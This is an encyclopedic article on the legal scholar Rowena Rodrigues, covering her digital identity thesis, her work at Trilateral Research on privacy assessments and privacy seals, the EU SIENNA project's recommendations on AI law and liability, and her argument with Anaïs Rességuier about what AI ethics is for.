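# Rowena Rodrigues: career and work on the law and ethics of AI

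## From digital identity law to Trilateral Research

Rowena Rodrigues is a legal scholar who works on the law and ethics of new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). She earned a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh and works at Trilateral Research, a company in the UK and Ireland that researches technology and society and builds AI products. Her writing on AI covers the harms that existing law handles badly, the purpose of AI ethics, and the case for a European AI agency. She wrote most of it with co-authors, and much of it began in projects that the European Union (EU) funded.

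Exaly's citation index page *Rowena Rodrigues* (2024) lists 13 papers with 327 citations as of February 2024. Three of the papers account for about three quarters of the citations. A 2020 article calling for AI ethics to recover its "teeth" had 91, a survey of AI's legal and human rights issues from the same year had 85, and a 2018 review of methods for practising ethics in research had 74. The count leaves out her reports for the European Commission and for EU projects, some of which are far longer than any of the articles and meant for the people who draft rules.

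### A thesis on identity in two legal systems

In her Edinburgh thesis, *Revisiting the legal regulation of digital identity*, Rodrigues (2011) asked how the law could match the global reach of digital identity and still fit local differences. Lilian Edwards and Burkhard Schafer, both scholars of law and technology, supervised the thesis, which is dated November 2011.

Digital identity here means the representation of a person in digital form. It includes the identifiers and authenticators used to access an account, claims about the person, records of relationships, and reputation. Criminal law, contract, intellectual property, tort, human rights and data protection law each govern only part of it. Rodrigues complained that the debate about regulating digital identity had developed in the digitally advanced West and had left out countries such as India, which were building a strong digital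 presence and had needs of their own.

Rodrigues compared the UK with India, expecting immense differences. She found some, but also a good deal of similarity, both in legal practice and in the wording of rules. She attributed the similarity largely to legal transplantation, India's habit of adopting rules from other legal systems. The choice of countries may also have contributed, because India's courts and codes grew out of British rule. She might have found less in common between the UK and Brazil or Japan.

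Similar rules can still fit one society worse than another. Rodrigues found that India had not rejected the transplanted law wholesale, but that there were signs of anomalies where it imposed Western cultural norms on a society ill prepared for them. In response, she tentatively proposed a "tri-elemental framework" that draws on two sources. One is dharma, the Indian philosophical and legal concept of right conduct and duty, with its elements of Sad Achara (good conduct), Vyavahara (legal dealings and procedure) and Prayaschitta (atonement). The other is the right to identity proposed by Paul De Hert, a legal scholar in Brussels, which Rodrigues considered the most universally relevant proposal in the field. The framework is a way of interpreting identity law, whatever its content, so that its meaning suits the local culture.

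The thesis drew on two earlier publications, one from 2008 on Indian forms of digital identity and anonymity and one from 2009 on how much control users have. The titles of Rodrigues's later articles don't mention the framework, but Rodrigues used the comparative method again, and De Hert became a co-author within three years. Rodrigues's documented qualification is this doctorate in law.

### Trilateral Research and how it earns its living

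*A Comparative Analysis of Privacy Impact Assessment in Six Countries* (Wright, Finn and Rodrigues, 2013) lists Trilateral as the affiliation of all three authors. It is the earliest dated evidence of Rodrigues at the company.

Trilateral Research was founded in 2004. In *Looking back, moving forward*, a talk on AI research ethics, Rodrigues (2022) described it as an "ethical AI company" of more than 120 people, with clients in law enforcement, defence, health, climate and public agencies. One of its products is CESIUM, a system for protecting children from exploitation. The company says in *How CESIUM is driving AI adoption, safety, innovation and inclusivity*, published by the trade body techUK, that the idea came in 2018 in response to British agencies' difficulty sharing data about children at risk. Trilateral's *Building Trust in Responsible AI* also lists a tool that anonymises sensitive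 data, software for documenting compliance, training, and advice on AI governance.

Trilateral's other business is grant-funded research. The European Commission publishes a call that describes a problem. Consortia of universities, companies and other bodies submit proposals, and the winners divide the work into packages. These produce deliverables, which are numbered reports due to the funder by fixed dates. SIENNA, a project on the ethics and human rights effects of genomics, human enhancement, and AI and robotics, is typical. According to Uppsala University's *SIENNA* (2017), it had just under €4 million for three and a half years, and the University of Twente in the Netherlands coordinated it with support from Trilateral. Its sister project SHERPA dealt with "smart information systems", the combination of AI and big data analytics. According to The Ethics Blog (2019), SIENNA, SHERPA and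 one further project together cost €10 million, all of it from Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020.

The front matter of SIENNA's deliverables shows how closely the funder tracks them. The first, by Howard, Rodrigues and Broadhead (2018), was due on 30 April 2018 and delivered that day. It credits Rodrigues and Stearns Broadhead with compiling particular sections and David Wright, Trilateral's managing partner, with reviewing the whole. A later deliverable, by Dainow, Brey and colleagues (2021), credits each chapter separately and lists Rodrigues first among chapter 4's three Trilateral authors. These credits make it easier to tell who did what than in most journal articles, though they don't show who in a consortium first thought of an idea.

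EU grants matter to a company of this size. LobbyFacts' *Trilateral Research*, which republishes entries from the EU's register of lobbyists, lists EU grants of €2.9 million for the year to March 2023 and €3.1 million for the following year, and names 25 EU projects. In Ireland, ten new jobs followed EU awards of €1.23 million, according to the Department of Enterprise's *Trilateral Research creates new opportunities in the South East* (2021). Because grants run out, the company has to keep finding consortia that will include it. In January 2026 it was advertising on a matchmaking site, in *Ethics and FAIR data management partner*, that it could carry out ethical, legal and human rights assessments within other people's projects.

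Trilateral also does contract research, in which a single client sets the question. Wright, Wadhwa and colleagues (2013) submitted *Privacy impact assessment and risk management* to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, after less than four months' work. Rodrigues was not on the team.

Trilateral Research sells help with AI governance, so it stands to gain when lawmakers demand more of it. LobbyFacts lists a January 2023 meeting between the firm and the staff of Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, on subjects that included the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. The firm's declared lobbying costs are small, at most €10,000 a year. Readers of Rodrigues's regulatory proposals have reason to keep her employer's interest in mind, though that interest is not evidence against the proposals.

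At the company, she was an Associate Partner in 2014 and a Senior Research Analyst in January 2018. In March 2021 the programme for SIENNA's final conference listed her as Senior Research Manager, presenting the regulatory and policy recommendations on AI and robotics. By October 2022 she was Head of Innovation and Research Services. In *Trilateral Research*, a message to a University of Nottingham mailing list, Stahl (2025) told colleagues about a conversation he had just had with Rodrigues "from Trilateral". He gave no job title, so the 2022 one is the latest on record.

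### Assessing privacy before the damage is done

Rodrigues's first work at Trilateral was on privacy impact assessment, in which an organisation planning a new system asks, before building it, whose privacy the system will affect and how to avoid or reduce the harm. Wright and colleagues insisted that the assessment is a process and that the report only documents it. The assessment should start while the design can still change, involve the people affected, and continue after the system is in use.

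The article drew on PIAF, a 22-month project that the Commission co-funded and that Trilateral carried out with the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the campaign group Privacy International. It compared official guidance in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US against 18 benchmarks, such as whether assessment is compulsory and whether anyone outside the organisation checks the result. No country did best on every benchmark. In Canada, a department seeking money for a programme had to submit an assessment signed by senior officials, but the Canadian directive did not provide for public consultation. The Australian state of Victoria had a screening test of 17 yes-or-no questions, in which a single yes was reason to consider a full assessment. Australia's federal guide treated consultation as basic, but no law there required an assessment.

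In January 2012 the Commission had proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), now the EU's main law on personal data. Article 33 of the draft required a "data protection impact assessment" for risky processing. Wright and colleagues thought this too narrow. An assessment confined to data would miss, for example, a programme of bodily searches, which invades privacy even if nobody records personal data. They also found that the draft emphasised producing a report, had no explicit provision on publishing it, and did not create a central register from which organisations could learn from each other's assessments.

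This rests on a distinction, taken partly from De Hert, between checking a project against legal requirements and asking whether it is legitimate and proportionate in the first place. A project can meet the requirements and still be a bad idea, and much of the later argument about AI ethics concerns the same point. The comparison is clearly limited as evidence because it mostly rates guidance documents, and good guidance may go unread. Canada was the only country for which it could cite audits of what departments had actually done. A further article on Rodrigues's list, *Evaluating privacy impact assessments* (2013), addresses the quality of the assessments themselves.

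### What a privacy seal is supposed to do

An impact assessment informs the organisation that carries it out, but customers still do not know how the company treats personal data. Economists call this gap in knowledge an information asymmetry. It also hurts careful companies, because they cannot easily prove that they are careful. Privacy seals are meant to close this gap. A seal on a website or product shows that someone has certified it against a privacy or data protection standard.

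The operator of a certification scheme sets requirements drawn from legislation or technical standards. An organisation applies, and a third party assesses whether it meets them. If it does, it receives a certificate, a seal or both, as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains. Under the GDPR as adopted, Article 42 certification is voluntary, renewable and lasts at most three years. The certifier or the regulator must withdraw it if the holder stops meeting the requirements, and a European board keeps a public register of the schemes.

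This only works if the requirements are meaningful, and in 2013 many were not. In April of that year, the European Commission's justice department and its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, launched a project to find out how an EU-wide seal might work. They commissioned a study from Trilateral, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the technology company Intrasoft. Rodrigues was the first-named of the seven authors, who included De Hert. Rodrigues, Barnard-Wills and colleagues (2014), in *EU Privacy seals project*, reviewed 25 existing schemes and found that every operator chose its own rules. One scheme required certified sites to have a privacy policy that "addresses" privacy issues, but didn't specify how. Another promised a policy in full compliance with the major search engines, which is not a legal standard. The researchers found a third scheme's terms of use only in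 an application that its operator had filed with the US government. Many schemes were about information security and had little on people's rights over their data. Schemes that followed EU data protection law had more specific and more open criteria.

A weak seal may be worse than none, because it gives the impression of good practice where there is none. The team considered six ways of fixing this:

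- soft encouragement from the Commission for the GDPR's own certification regime
- adding data protection to an existing EU certification scheme
- an EU body that accredits the certifiers
- a harmonised European standard for seals
- certification by national data protection authorities, using EU criteria
- full regulation

Rodrigues and colleagues then estimated what each option would cost and how it would affect ten groups and interests, from individuals and small firms to existing seal operators. They found the mildest option, soft encouragement, "particularly problematic" because it had the highest potential for negative effects on many of the groups. They expected accreditation, certification by the authorities and full regulation all to affect stakeholders strongly. The schemes did not yet exist, so the scores are expert judgement, informed by the team's earlier research and a Brussels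 workshop with over 50 regulators, seal issuers, academics and industry representatives. The options can also be combined, so the ranking does not identify a single best choice.

The law changed while they worked, and certification ended up in Article 42 of the GDPR. In 2016 Rodrigues, Barnard-Wills and colleagues re-examined the regulation's provisions in *The future of privacy certification in Europe* and found that they left substantial room for different arrangements, so someone still had to decide what kind of seal Europe would have.

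*Privacy and Data Protection Seals* (Rodrigues and Papakonstantinou, 2018) collects chapters on certification in the EU, on the seals that the data protection authorities of France and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein ran themselves, and on practice in the US, Japan, Canada, Australia and India. The publisher presented it as the first comprehensive book on the subject since the EU adopted the GDPR. It also includes an economic analysis of seals as a remedy for information asymmetry, and case studies that extend the subject beyond websites to emerging technologies.

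Rodrigues's seven-page closing chapter is titled *What Next for Privacy Seals?*, a question the team had already answered in detail in its 2014 study. The team thought the criteria for a European seal should be written openly with the help of the affected parties and be free for anyone to read. The criteria should be specific enough for certifiers to apply rigorously and consistently across the EU, and be reviewed at least every three to five years to keep up with technology and public expectations. They should not help certified organisations evade their legal duties. The team also wanted certified organisations to report material changes to their systems before making them, and recommended penalties for unauthorised use of the seal.

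### From privacy to the ethics of research

Research ethics often lacks the kind of standard that data protection law gives certifiers, and the SATORI project addressed this problem. It ran from January 2014 to September 2017 with 17 partners from 13 countries, according to *Periodic Report Summary 3* on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects. The Commission had asked for a plan on "ethics assessment". The project's coordinator, the Twente philosopher Philip Brey, defined the term on the Danish Board of Technology's *SATORI* page as identifying and evaluating the ethical issues in research and innovation.

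Universities, funders and companies all carried out ethics assessment in their own ways, and SATORI aimed to give them a common framework. The partners planned first to inventory existing practice, then to outline a framework, and later to study whether it could become a formal standard, according to CORDIS. They also planned to examine whether ethics assessment is worth what it costs. The approach resembles that of the seals study in listing what exists, finding the gaps and proposing a common European scheme.

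Rodrigues's publications from this period include a 2017 chapter on the state of ethical assessment in light of SATORI's findings and the much-cited 2018 review of methods for practising ethics in research. She also co-wrote articles on surveillance (2015) and on privacy when emergency services use social media (2018). AI was not yet her main subject, but by the time SIENNA began in October 2017, again coordinated by Twente, she had done both kinds of work it required, legal comparison and ethical assessment.

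Rodrigues was still interested in research ethics in October 2022, when she presented irecs, a new three-year EU project to train research ethics committees in judging new technologies. These committees review proposals before work begins. She pointed out that they concentrate on harm to a study's participants, and that AI research needs a wider view. For example, a team that trains a face recognition system on purchased photographs may have no participants, but the finished product can still harm people the researchers never met. Rodrigues wanted committees to get help in judging effects on society and to review AI projects more than once, since unassessed risks carry over into products and create liabilities.

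In the same talk, she said a good code of AI ethics needs precise objectives, some means of reaching them, monitoring and enforcement, and regular review. Nearly the same requirements appear in the 2014 study of seals. Rodrigues had spent years working on privacy marks that made broad promises with few specifics before the many sets of AI principles appeared, and that work is at least one source of her impatience with vague ethics codes.

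The EU-funded work in which Rodrigues has a documented part is as follows.

| Project | Dates | Subject | Rodrigues's documented role |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIAF | January 2011 to October 2012 | Privacy impact assessment | Co-author of a 2013 article drawing on its research |
| EU Privacy Seals study | Began April 2013; report on policy options 2014 | An EU-wide privacy certification scheme | First-named author of the 2014 report |
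| SATORI | January 2014 to September 2017 | Ethics assessment of research and innovation | Author of a 2017 chapter on its findings |
| SIENNA | October 2017 to March 2021 | Genomics, human enhancement, AI and robotics | Contributor to deliverables; presented the AI regulatory recommendations in 2021 |
| SHERPA | Under way in 2019 | AI combined with big data analytics | Co-author of a 2022 article on a European AI agency |
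| irecs | October 2022 to September 2025 | Training for research ethics committees | Presented the project in October 2022 |

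## The SIENNA project and the legal gaps around AI

Philip Brey coordinated SIENNA's thirteen partners, who followed the same plan for genomics, human enhancement, and AI and robotics. They reviewed the technology, analysed the law and the ethics, asked members of the public for their views, and then drafted proposals. The deliverables are numbered by work package, so D4.2 is the second report of the fourth work package, which covered AI and robotics.

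Rodrigues worked mainly on the law of AI. She led D4.2, a 2019 comparison of twelve countries, and the AI section of D5.6, a set of recommendations for changing the law published in July 2020. Konrad Siemaszko of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Poland was the lead contributor to D5.6 as a whole. Rodrigues's colleagues at Trilateral, Nicole Santiago and Anaïs Rességuier, contributed to the AI section, which Trilateral then condensed into policy briefs.

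### Twelve countries and one set of questions

D4.2 is SIENNA's *Analysis of the legal and human rights requirements for AI and robotics*. Researchers first reported on the law of Brazil, China, France, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland, South Africa, Spain, Sweden, the UK and the US. Rodrigues, Siemaszko and Zuzanna Warso then compared the country reports and added an analysis of international and EU law.

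Rodrigues (2019) covered the UK in *Law, AI and robotics*, and her first draft, from June 2018, served to test the questions for the other countries. The researchers asked whether AI had led to changes in constitutional or human rights law and whether anyone planned new legislation. They then looked at four narrower issues: discrimination by algorithms, ownership of works that AI creates, legal status for robots, and liability for the damage robots cause. They picked these issues because they were prominent in policy debates, common in legal scholarship, and likely to affect human rights.

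One of the methods was functional comparison, in which researchers start from a problem and look for whatever rules deal with it, even if those rules have another name or purpose. It suited the subject because the UK had no law specific to AI and robotics but had plenty that applied to them. The Equality Act 2010 doesn't mention algorithms, but it forbids anyone who provides a service to the public from discriminating, and one legal commentator thought this covered online recruitment agencies that use algorithms. Copyright law already had a rule for works without a human author, which treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as the author. That rule could fail if an AI system became so autonomous that nobody had made the arrangements, and patent law had no express rule.

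Siemaszko, Rodrigues and Slokenberga (2020) write in *Recommendations for the enhancement of the existing legal frameworks* (D5.6) that none of the twelve countries reported a major change to its constitutional or human rights legislation in direct response to AI. This finding covers legislation, not how well courts and regulators were coping. It also soon became dated, as Rodrigues's UK report stops at 6 December 2018, more than two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

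SIENNA's researchers later examined their own method, and Rodrigues assessed how it had worked for AI and robotics. In *Report on adapting methods for legal analysis of emerging technologies*, Siemaszko (2021) concluded that the original instructions were flexible enough for three very different fields but left important choices open. Researchers had to find the key legal issues in the literature, with no explanation of how to choose among them and little advice on how to judge whether a law was adequate.

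The first omission matters for D4.2 because a team that selects issues by prominence will tend to find those that lawyers already discuss. To correct for this, Siemaszko proposed asking whose interests an analysis leaves out, an approach from feminist legal scholarship. He also advised against looking only for what is new about a technology. Mining cobalt for batteries, for example, raises labour and environmental problems that are not unique to AI, but an analysis that ignores them for that reason misses part of how AI affects people.

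### Ten issues and the people exposed to them

Rodrigues widened the list in her own article, *Legal and human rights issues of AI* (Rodrigues, 2020), which covers ten issues, from opaque algorithms to lack of accountability. For each issue, she set out existing solutions and remaining challenges, according to a summary on The Ethics Blog. D5.6, published the same year, includes actions relevant to all ten issues, though the team arranged them under different headings. The team also noted possible obstacles to each action.

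| Issue in the 2020 article | An action that D5.6 recommended | Obstacle the team expected |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic transparency | Make developers disclose design parameters and information about their datasets after accidents | Conflicts with security, intellectual property and confidentiality |
| Cybersecurity vulnerabilities | Make manufacturers block uploads of software that affects safety | Resistance, and in some cases technical infeasibility |
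| Unfairness, bias and discrimination | Extend discrimination law to grounds such as financial status | Disagreement over which characteristics to protect |
| Lack of contestability | Create complaints and redress mechanisms that people can actually use | Resources and funding |
| Legal personhood | Do not create a special legal status for autonomous systems | Personhood is a matter for national law, and divisive |
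| Intellectual property | Make patent applicants affirm that their application does not violate core human rights | Extreme push-back from industry; unclear effect on open source |
| Adverse effects on workers | Have the International Labour Organization review the effects and adopt a policy or convention | Resources and consensus |
| Privacy and data protection | Ban or pause biometric recognition that facilitates mass surveillance | Governments' own drive to fund and adopt such technology |
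| Liability for damage | Clarify what counts as a "product" in EU liability law | Doubt about how widely this would change the law across Europe |
| Lack of accountability | Require record keeping, provision of information and audits | Resistance to tracking and verification |

Most of these obstacles are about money or about people who would lose from the change, so more legal analysis will not remove them. The patent proposal looks the weakest of the ten. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, so refusing one does not keep a harmful invention off the market. The team made the proposal partly because companies use intellectual property to restrict access to information about their systems, but a declaration about human rights would not make that information available.

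Rodrigues argued that international human rights treaties are relevant to most of the ten issues even though they do not mention AI. Siemaszko and colleagues agreed. They preferred to have the UN committees that oversee the existing treaties explain how these apply to AI, and gave a new human rights treaty for AI the lowest of their four priority levels because it would take a long time and lacked global consensus. In the UK report, Rodrigues had already complained that the national debate centred on privacy and data protection. She wanted it to cover other rights that AI strongly affects, including the rights to life, to liberty and security, and to freedom of thought and conscience.

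A list of rights sets out what everyone is owed. In the article, Rodrigues added the frame of vulnerability to examine who is exposed to harm from AI and why. Suppose an algorithm wrongly stops a benefits claimant's payment and wrongly refuses a well-paid engineer a loan. Both may have a right to challenge the decision, but the engineer can try another bank, while the claimant may have no savings, lawyer or other place to apply. Rodrigues saw three uses for the frame: reducing the harmful effects, building the resilience of vulnerable communities, and tackling the causes of their vulnerability. A court that enforces a right after a violation mostly reduces the harmful effects.

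The frame is harder to turn into law. Siemaszko and colleagues recommended that the Commission expand its list of vulnerable groups to include children, elderly people, people with disabilities, minorities, excluded people, inhabitants of poor countries and recipients of social welfare. These groups make up a large share of humanity, so protection for all of them would not be very special. A list of groups also shows only who is exposed, not why. A well-paid engineer who belongs to none of these groups may be just as helpless as a welfare recipient when a hospital's diagnostic system makes a mistake. The article's focus on causes would cover that case, so it seems the better guide for anyone drafting rules.

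### Who pays when a robot causes harm

One of the ten gaps is liability for damage. In 2020, a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot after a faulty software update had two main routes to compensation in the EU. National fault law required proof that somebody's carelessness had caused the injury. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 made the producer pay for damage from a defective product, even if the producer had not been careless.

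The directive was a poor fit for the robot. It defined products as movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether software alone counted as a product. The victim had to prove the defect and its link to the injury, which is difficult if only the manufacturer understands the system. A producer could also escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on the market, so it might not be liable for a defect introduced by a later update.

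The UK had a neater solution for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, Rodrigues explained, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim does not have to work out whether the sensor, the code or the owner was at fault. The insurer can limit or exclude its liability to the insured person for accidents caused by prohibited software changes or a failure to install safety-critical updates. But the scheme relies on the compulsory insurance that already existed for cars, and delivery robots had no such system.

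Another idea was to make the robot itself a legal person that victims could sue. Some legal scholars thought UK company law already came close to allowing this, because two companies could form a limited liability partnership and agree to treat an autonomous system's acts as the partnership's own. They admitted the proposal was untested. Rodrigues reported it alongside the opposing view of the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two lawyers, who argued that legal personhood for machines was morally unnecessary and would cause legal trouble, because unscrupulous people could hide behind the machine. Suing a robot with no assets would also be useless. Siemaszko and colleagues agreed with Bryson and advised the EU not to pursue a special legal status for autonomous systems at that time.

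They recommended three changes to liability law instead. Within two years, the EU should clarify the definition of "product" and ensure compensation for damage from products made defective by their software. Within three to five years, it should set up a general fund to pay for uninsured damage caused by robots. SIENNA's policy brief for EU institutions, *Enhancing EU legal frameworks for AI & robotics* (2020), repeated all three recommendations and proposed a central EU register of products and algorithms that had harmed people or property.

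On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a revised Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

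The EU adopted only the first, the revised Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that go on the market after that date, while the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it still controls the product, for example through updates. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

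In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. It withdrew the directive later that year, which left fault-based claims to each country's law.

A pedestrian injured by a new delivery robot is therefore much better off than in 2020, but the benefits claimant is not, because the revised directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It also applies only to manufacturers and others who supply the product, so it does not help someone harmed by an organisation's careless use of a system that has no defect. The vulnerable people Rodrigues draws attention to often suffer the kinds of harm that the directive leaves out.

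Two of SIENNA's three recommendations on liability have therefore become law, though later than the team wanted. There is no general EU fund for damage by robots, and the revised directive leaves compensation schemes to the member states. The team's advice on liability was sound but not unusual, and it is hard to say how much SIENNA contributed. The Commission had published its own report on the gaps in safety and liability law in February 2020, five months before D5.6, and a European Parliament committee was discussing a draft on AI liability that May.

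### Urgency in Brussels, patience in the capitals

Siemaszko and colleagues set a deadline for each recommendation in D5.6. Level 1 meant action within twelve months, level 2 within two years, level 3 within three to five years and level 4 within five to ten. They said the EU's most urgent task was to create a specific regulatory framework for AI and robotics products and services. Level 1 also included a review of how companies handle complaints about AI, a commitment to reduce surveillance, and bans on large-scale scoring of individuals and on racial profiling by AI. Level 2 included the creation of an EU agency for AI. They wanted the law to set "hard lines", and cited Rodrigues's article on toothless ethics, from the same month, to argue against using ethics to avoid necessary legislation.

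Not all of these lines were firm. At the international level, the team recommended prohibiting racial profiling by AI outright. For the EU, it recommended a prohibition "by default", with strict controls if the technique is used anyway. A police force could read the EU version as allowing racial profiling as long as it follows the controls. On biometric surveillance, the team offered the EU a choice between very different policies, from banning, prohibiting or pausing the technology to strengthening oversight.

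SIENNA's *Responsible AI and robotics* (2021), a policy brief for ministries, parliaments and regulators, recommended "not jumping the gun on new regulation". It advised national governments to first assess carefully whether they need new rules, considering their international obligations and the national interest. Rodrigues had already recommended caution in the UK report, to avoid the effects of "hasty and ill-considered regulation".

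The two sets of advice agree on the whole, if the EU goes first. The team's main aim for Europe was consistency, and 27 national AI laws would have worked against it. The deadlines in D5.6 also put the EU first. Clarifying product liability is a level 2 task for the EU, while revising national liability law is at level 3, so a government that followed the timetable would wait to see what the EU did. The team also told EU institutions to know when not to regulate. Members of the public on SIENNA's citizen panels, especially in Germany, had worried that European rules could slow technical progress and make Europe less competitive, a concern the team thought needed further deliberation.

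Some tension remains on this reading. D5.6 told national parliaments to prohibit automated facial recognition in public places within a year, and to review its use, which would mean making new regulation quickly. A possible reply is that some uses are harmful enough to ban before the full assessment is finished, and elsewhere D5.6 does separate clear prohibitions from the slower work of adapting existing law. The policy brief lost that distinction. It listed fifteen measures for national governments, including the ban, without the priority levels, and added the warning about haste at the end. A minister who read only the brief could cite it to support either a quick ban or doing nothing for now.

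Siemaszko later warned against both concluding too quickly that the law is out of date and clinging to it too rigidly. He advised researchers to ask, case by case, whether each rule still serves its purpose. A rule can fail by covering too little or too much, either as written or as officials enforce it. By that test, the 1985 liability rules needed changing for software, but the UK's Equality Act perhaps did not need changing for algorithms.

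The EU adopted a legal framework for AI, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act sets duties according to risk and bans certain kinds of social scoring, both of which resemble what SIENNA had recommended. It restricts police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, but does not ban facial recognition there altogether.

### What the European Commission took up

Rodrigues was also the first-named contributor to *Sustainability plan* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and colleagues, 2021), SIENNA's account of its own influence. It recorded that the European Parliament's research service had cited D4.2 in a study of AI ethics in September 2020, and that SIENNA had contributed to seven public consultations on AI policy. Trilateral had emailed the EU brief to contacts in the EU institutions, and the national brief had gone to policymakers in 39 countries. Sending the briefs is no evidence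 that anyone acted on them, and Rodrigues and her colleagues had an interest in showing the funder that the project had made a difference.

The evidence is firmer for a different part of SIENNA. Brey and Brandt Dainow, also at Twente, developed a method called ethics by design, which helps developers build ethical requirements into an AI system from the start of its design. An earlier version came from SHERPA. The Commission used SIENNA's version as the basis for guidance on AI projects seeking money from Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020. In March 2021 SIENNA trained Commission staff and outside ethics experts in the method.

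Rodrigues's part in this was small. Resseguier, Brey and colleagues (2021) presented the method in SIENNA's report on tools for ethical AI, which lists Rodrigues as a reviewer, not a contributor. The clearest case of the Commission adopting something from SIENNA is a procedure for research applicants that her colleagues wrote. Her own work was on legislation, where many others were giving similar advice.

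Rodrigues did further develop another of the project's methods, socio-economic impact assessment. This examines what a technology does, or may do, to society and the economy, including effects that may break no law and violate no right. SIENNA (2018) included such an assessment in its first review of AI and robotics. The project later drew up a general version for new technologies, and Rodrigues published an article on these assessments in 2022. The article extends her earlier work on privacy impact assessment to a much wider set of effects. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, Trilateral planned to refine the method and use it in its own work.

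## What AI ethics is for: the argument about teeth

In July 2020, the same month SIENNA published its recommendations for changing the law, Rodrigues and her Trilateral colleague Anaïs Rességuier published *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, an article about the purpose of ethics (Rességuier and Rodrigues, 2020). They addressed a common complaint that AI ethics has no teeth, meaning that nothing happens to a company that ignores it. They agreed that AI ethics was largely ineffective, but blamed the form it had taken. They argued that ethics has powerful teeth, which people working on AI barely use. Rességuier is the first author and developed the philosophical side of the argument in her own later work, so it would be wrong to credit it mainly to Rodrigues.

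In an earlier joint post, published on the blog Ethics Dialogues in June 2019, the two called human autonomy the "underdog" in the ethical and legal debate about AI. Autonomy did appear in the guidelines. That year, Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls condensed several lists of AI principles into five core ones and included autonomy among them. If autonomy was still an underdog, a value can be listed and yet get little attention, which is close to the complaint the two made a year later.

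### Ethics as a soft kind of law

In the late 2010s governments, companies and international bodies, including the European Commission's expert group, Google and the OECD, published lists of general principles for AI. Anna Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 such documents in 2019 and found that 73 included transparency and 68 included justice or fairness. Under this principles approach, developers are supposed to apply the listed values.

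Rességuier and Rodrigues think the approach rests on a "law conception of ethics", which treats ethics as a softer copy of the law. The phrase comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) that "ought" and "obligation", in their special moral sense, date from a time when people believed in a God who laid down the moral law. Philosophers who stopped relying on this lawgiver but kept using the words were left with commands that nobody had issued. AI principles are open to a similar objection. They set out what developers must do, as a statute would, but no legislature passed them and no court applies them.

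Van Maanen (2022) adopts the term in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* and notes that such ethics may either try to resemble law or supply material for making it. The second role is much easier to defend. As Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) point out in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, the Commission's expert guidelines informed the negotiation of the AI Act, so a list of principles can be an early draft of binding rules.

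Principles become a problem when they replace law. A law can strictly limit what a company may sell, while a principle usually leaves the company to decide what counts as fair or transparent. Rességuier and Rodrigues therefore think that industry prefers principles and can use them to avoid binding rules, a practice known as ethics washing. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, gives the example of an outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its projects against its AI principles. The council could not veto or halt a project.

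Such cases show that voluntary ethics can be weak, but we can't tell whether it delayed a law without knowing what legislators would otherwise have done. In Europe, ethics washing at least did not prevent legislation, since the EU adopted the AI Act five years after its experts published their guidelines.

### Teeth that are not sanctions

Rességuier and Rodrigues use "teeth" to mean an ability to notice what is new in a situation, including things the existing rules have no term for, whereas critics who call AI ethics toothless mean that it has no penalties. Segerdahl, a philosopher at Uppsala University, summarises Rességuier and Rodrigues's aim as an ethics that "constantly renews our ability to see the new".

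AI keeps producing new uses for robots, new ways for governments and companies to monitor people, and new ways for people to depend on technology. Suppose a lonely teenager treats a chatbot as a friend. A developer working from a 2018 list of principles may confirm that the chatbot protects the teenager's data and makes clear that it is a machine, and stop there. Someone paying attention would also ask how the friendship affects the teenager.

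For this reason, the paper recommends that ethicists work closely with social scientists. Segerdahl agrees but adds that ethicists must also question their own discipline's methods and concepts. This is a useful addition because sociologists, like engineers with their checklists, can become attached to familiar theories.

The article therefore leaves it to law to restrain companies and uses ethics to identify what needs restraining, so ethics still lacks the penalties that critics found missing. Some scholars express a similar idea by calling ethics regulation's "critical best friend". In their view, regulation removes some of the pressures that limit people's choices about how to live, while ethics provides a way to keep questioning whether the regulation's own limits are justified. They warn that even opponents of ethics washing should not treat the two as rivals, because they could defeat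 ethics washing but lose a means of criticising the law. Rességuier and Rodrigues can accept all of this, because their objection is to using ethics as a substitute for law.

### What attention to context would notice

The following year, Rességuier and Rodrigues (2021) turned the argument into advice in *Ethics as attention to context*. Rességuier is again the first of two authors, although one database adds the referees' names and a library catalogue lists Rodrigues first (Rodrigues and Rességuier, 2021). One referee approved the article and two approved it with reservations.

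In this article, Rességuier and Rodrigues grant that principles have value and propose to complement them, drawing on the ethics of care, a feminist tradition that began with Carol Gilligan's work in the 1980s. Care ethicists object that philosophers arrive at general principles by leaving out the particulars of people's lives. The standard example is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own race, sex or wealth, so that they cannot favour themselves. Rességuier and Rodrigues think this kind of abstraction suits AI especially badly, because the industry already presents its products as immaterial. The "cloud", for instance, consists of giant data centres that use a lot of energy. They are a little hard on Rawls, who meant the veil to protect whoever turned out to be worst off.

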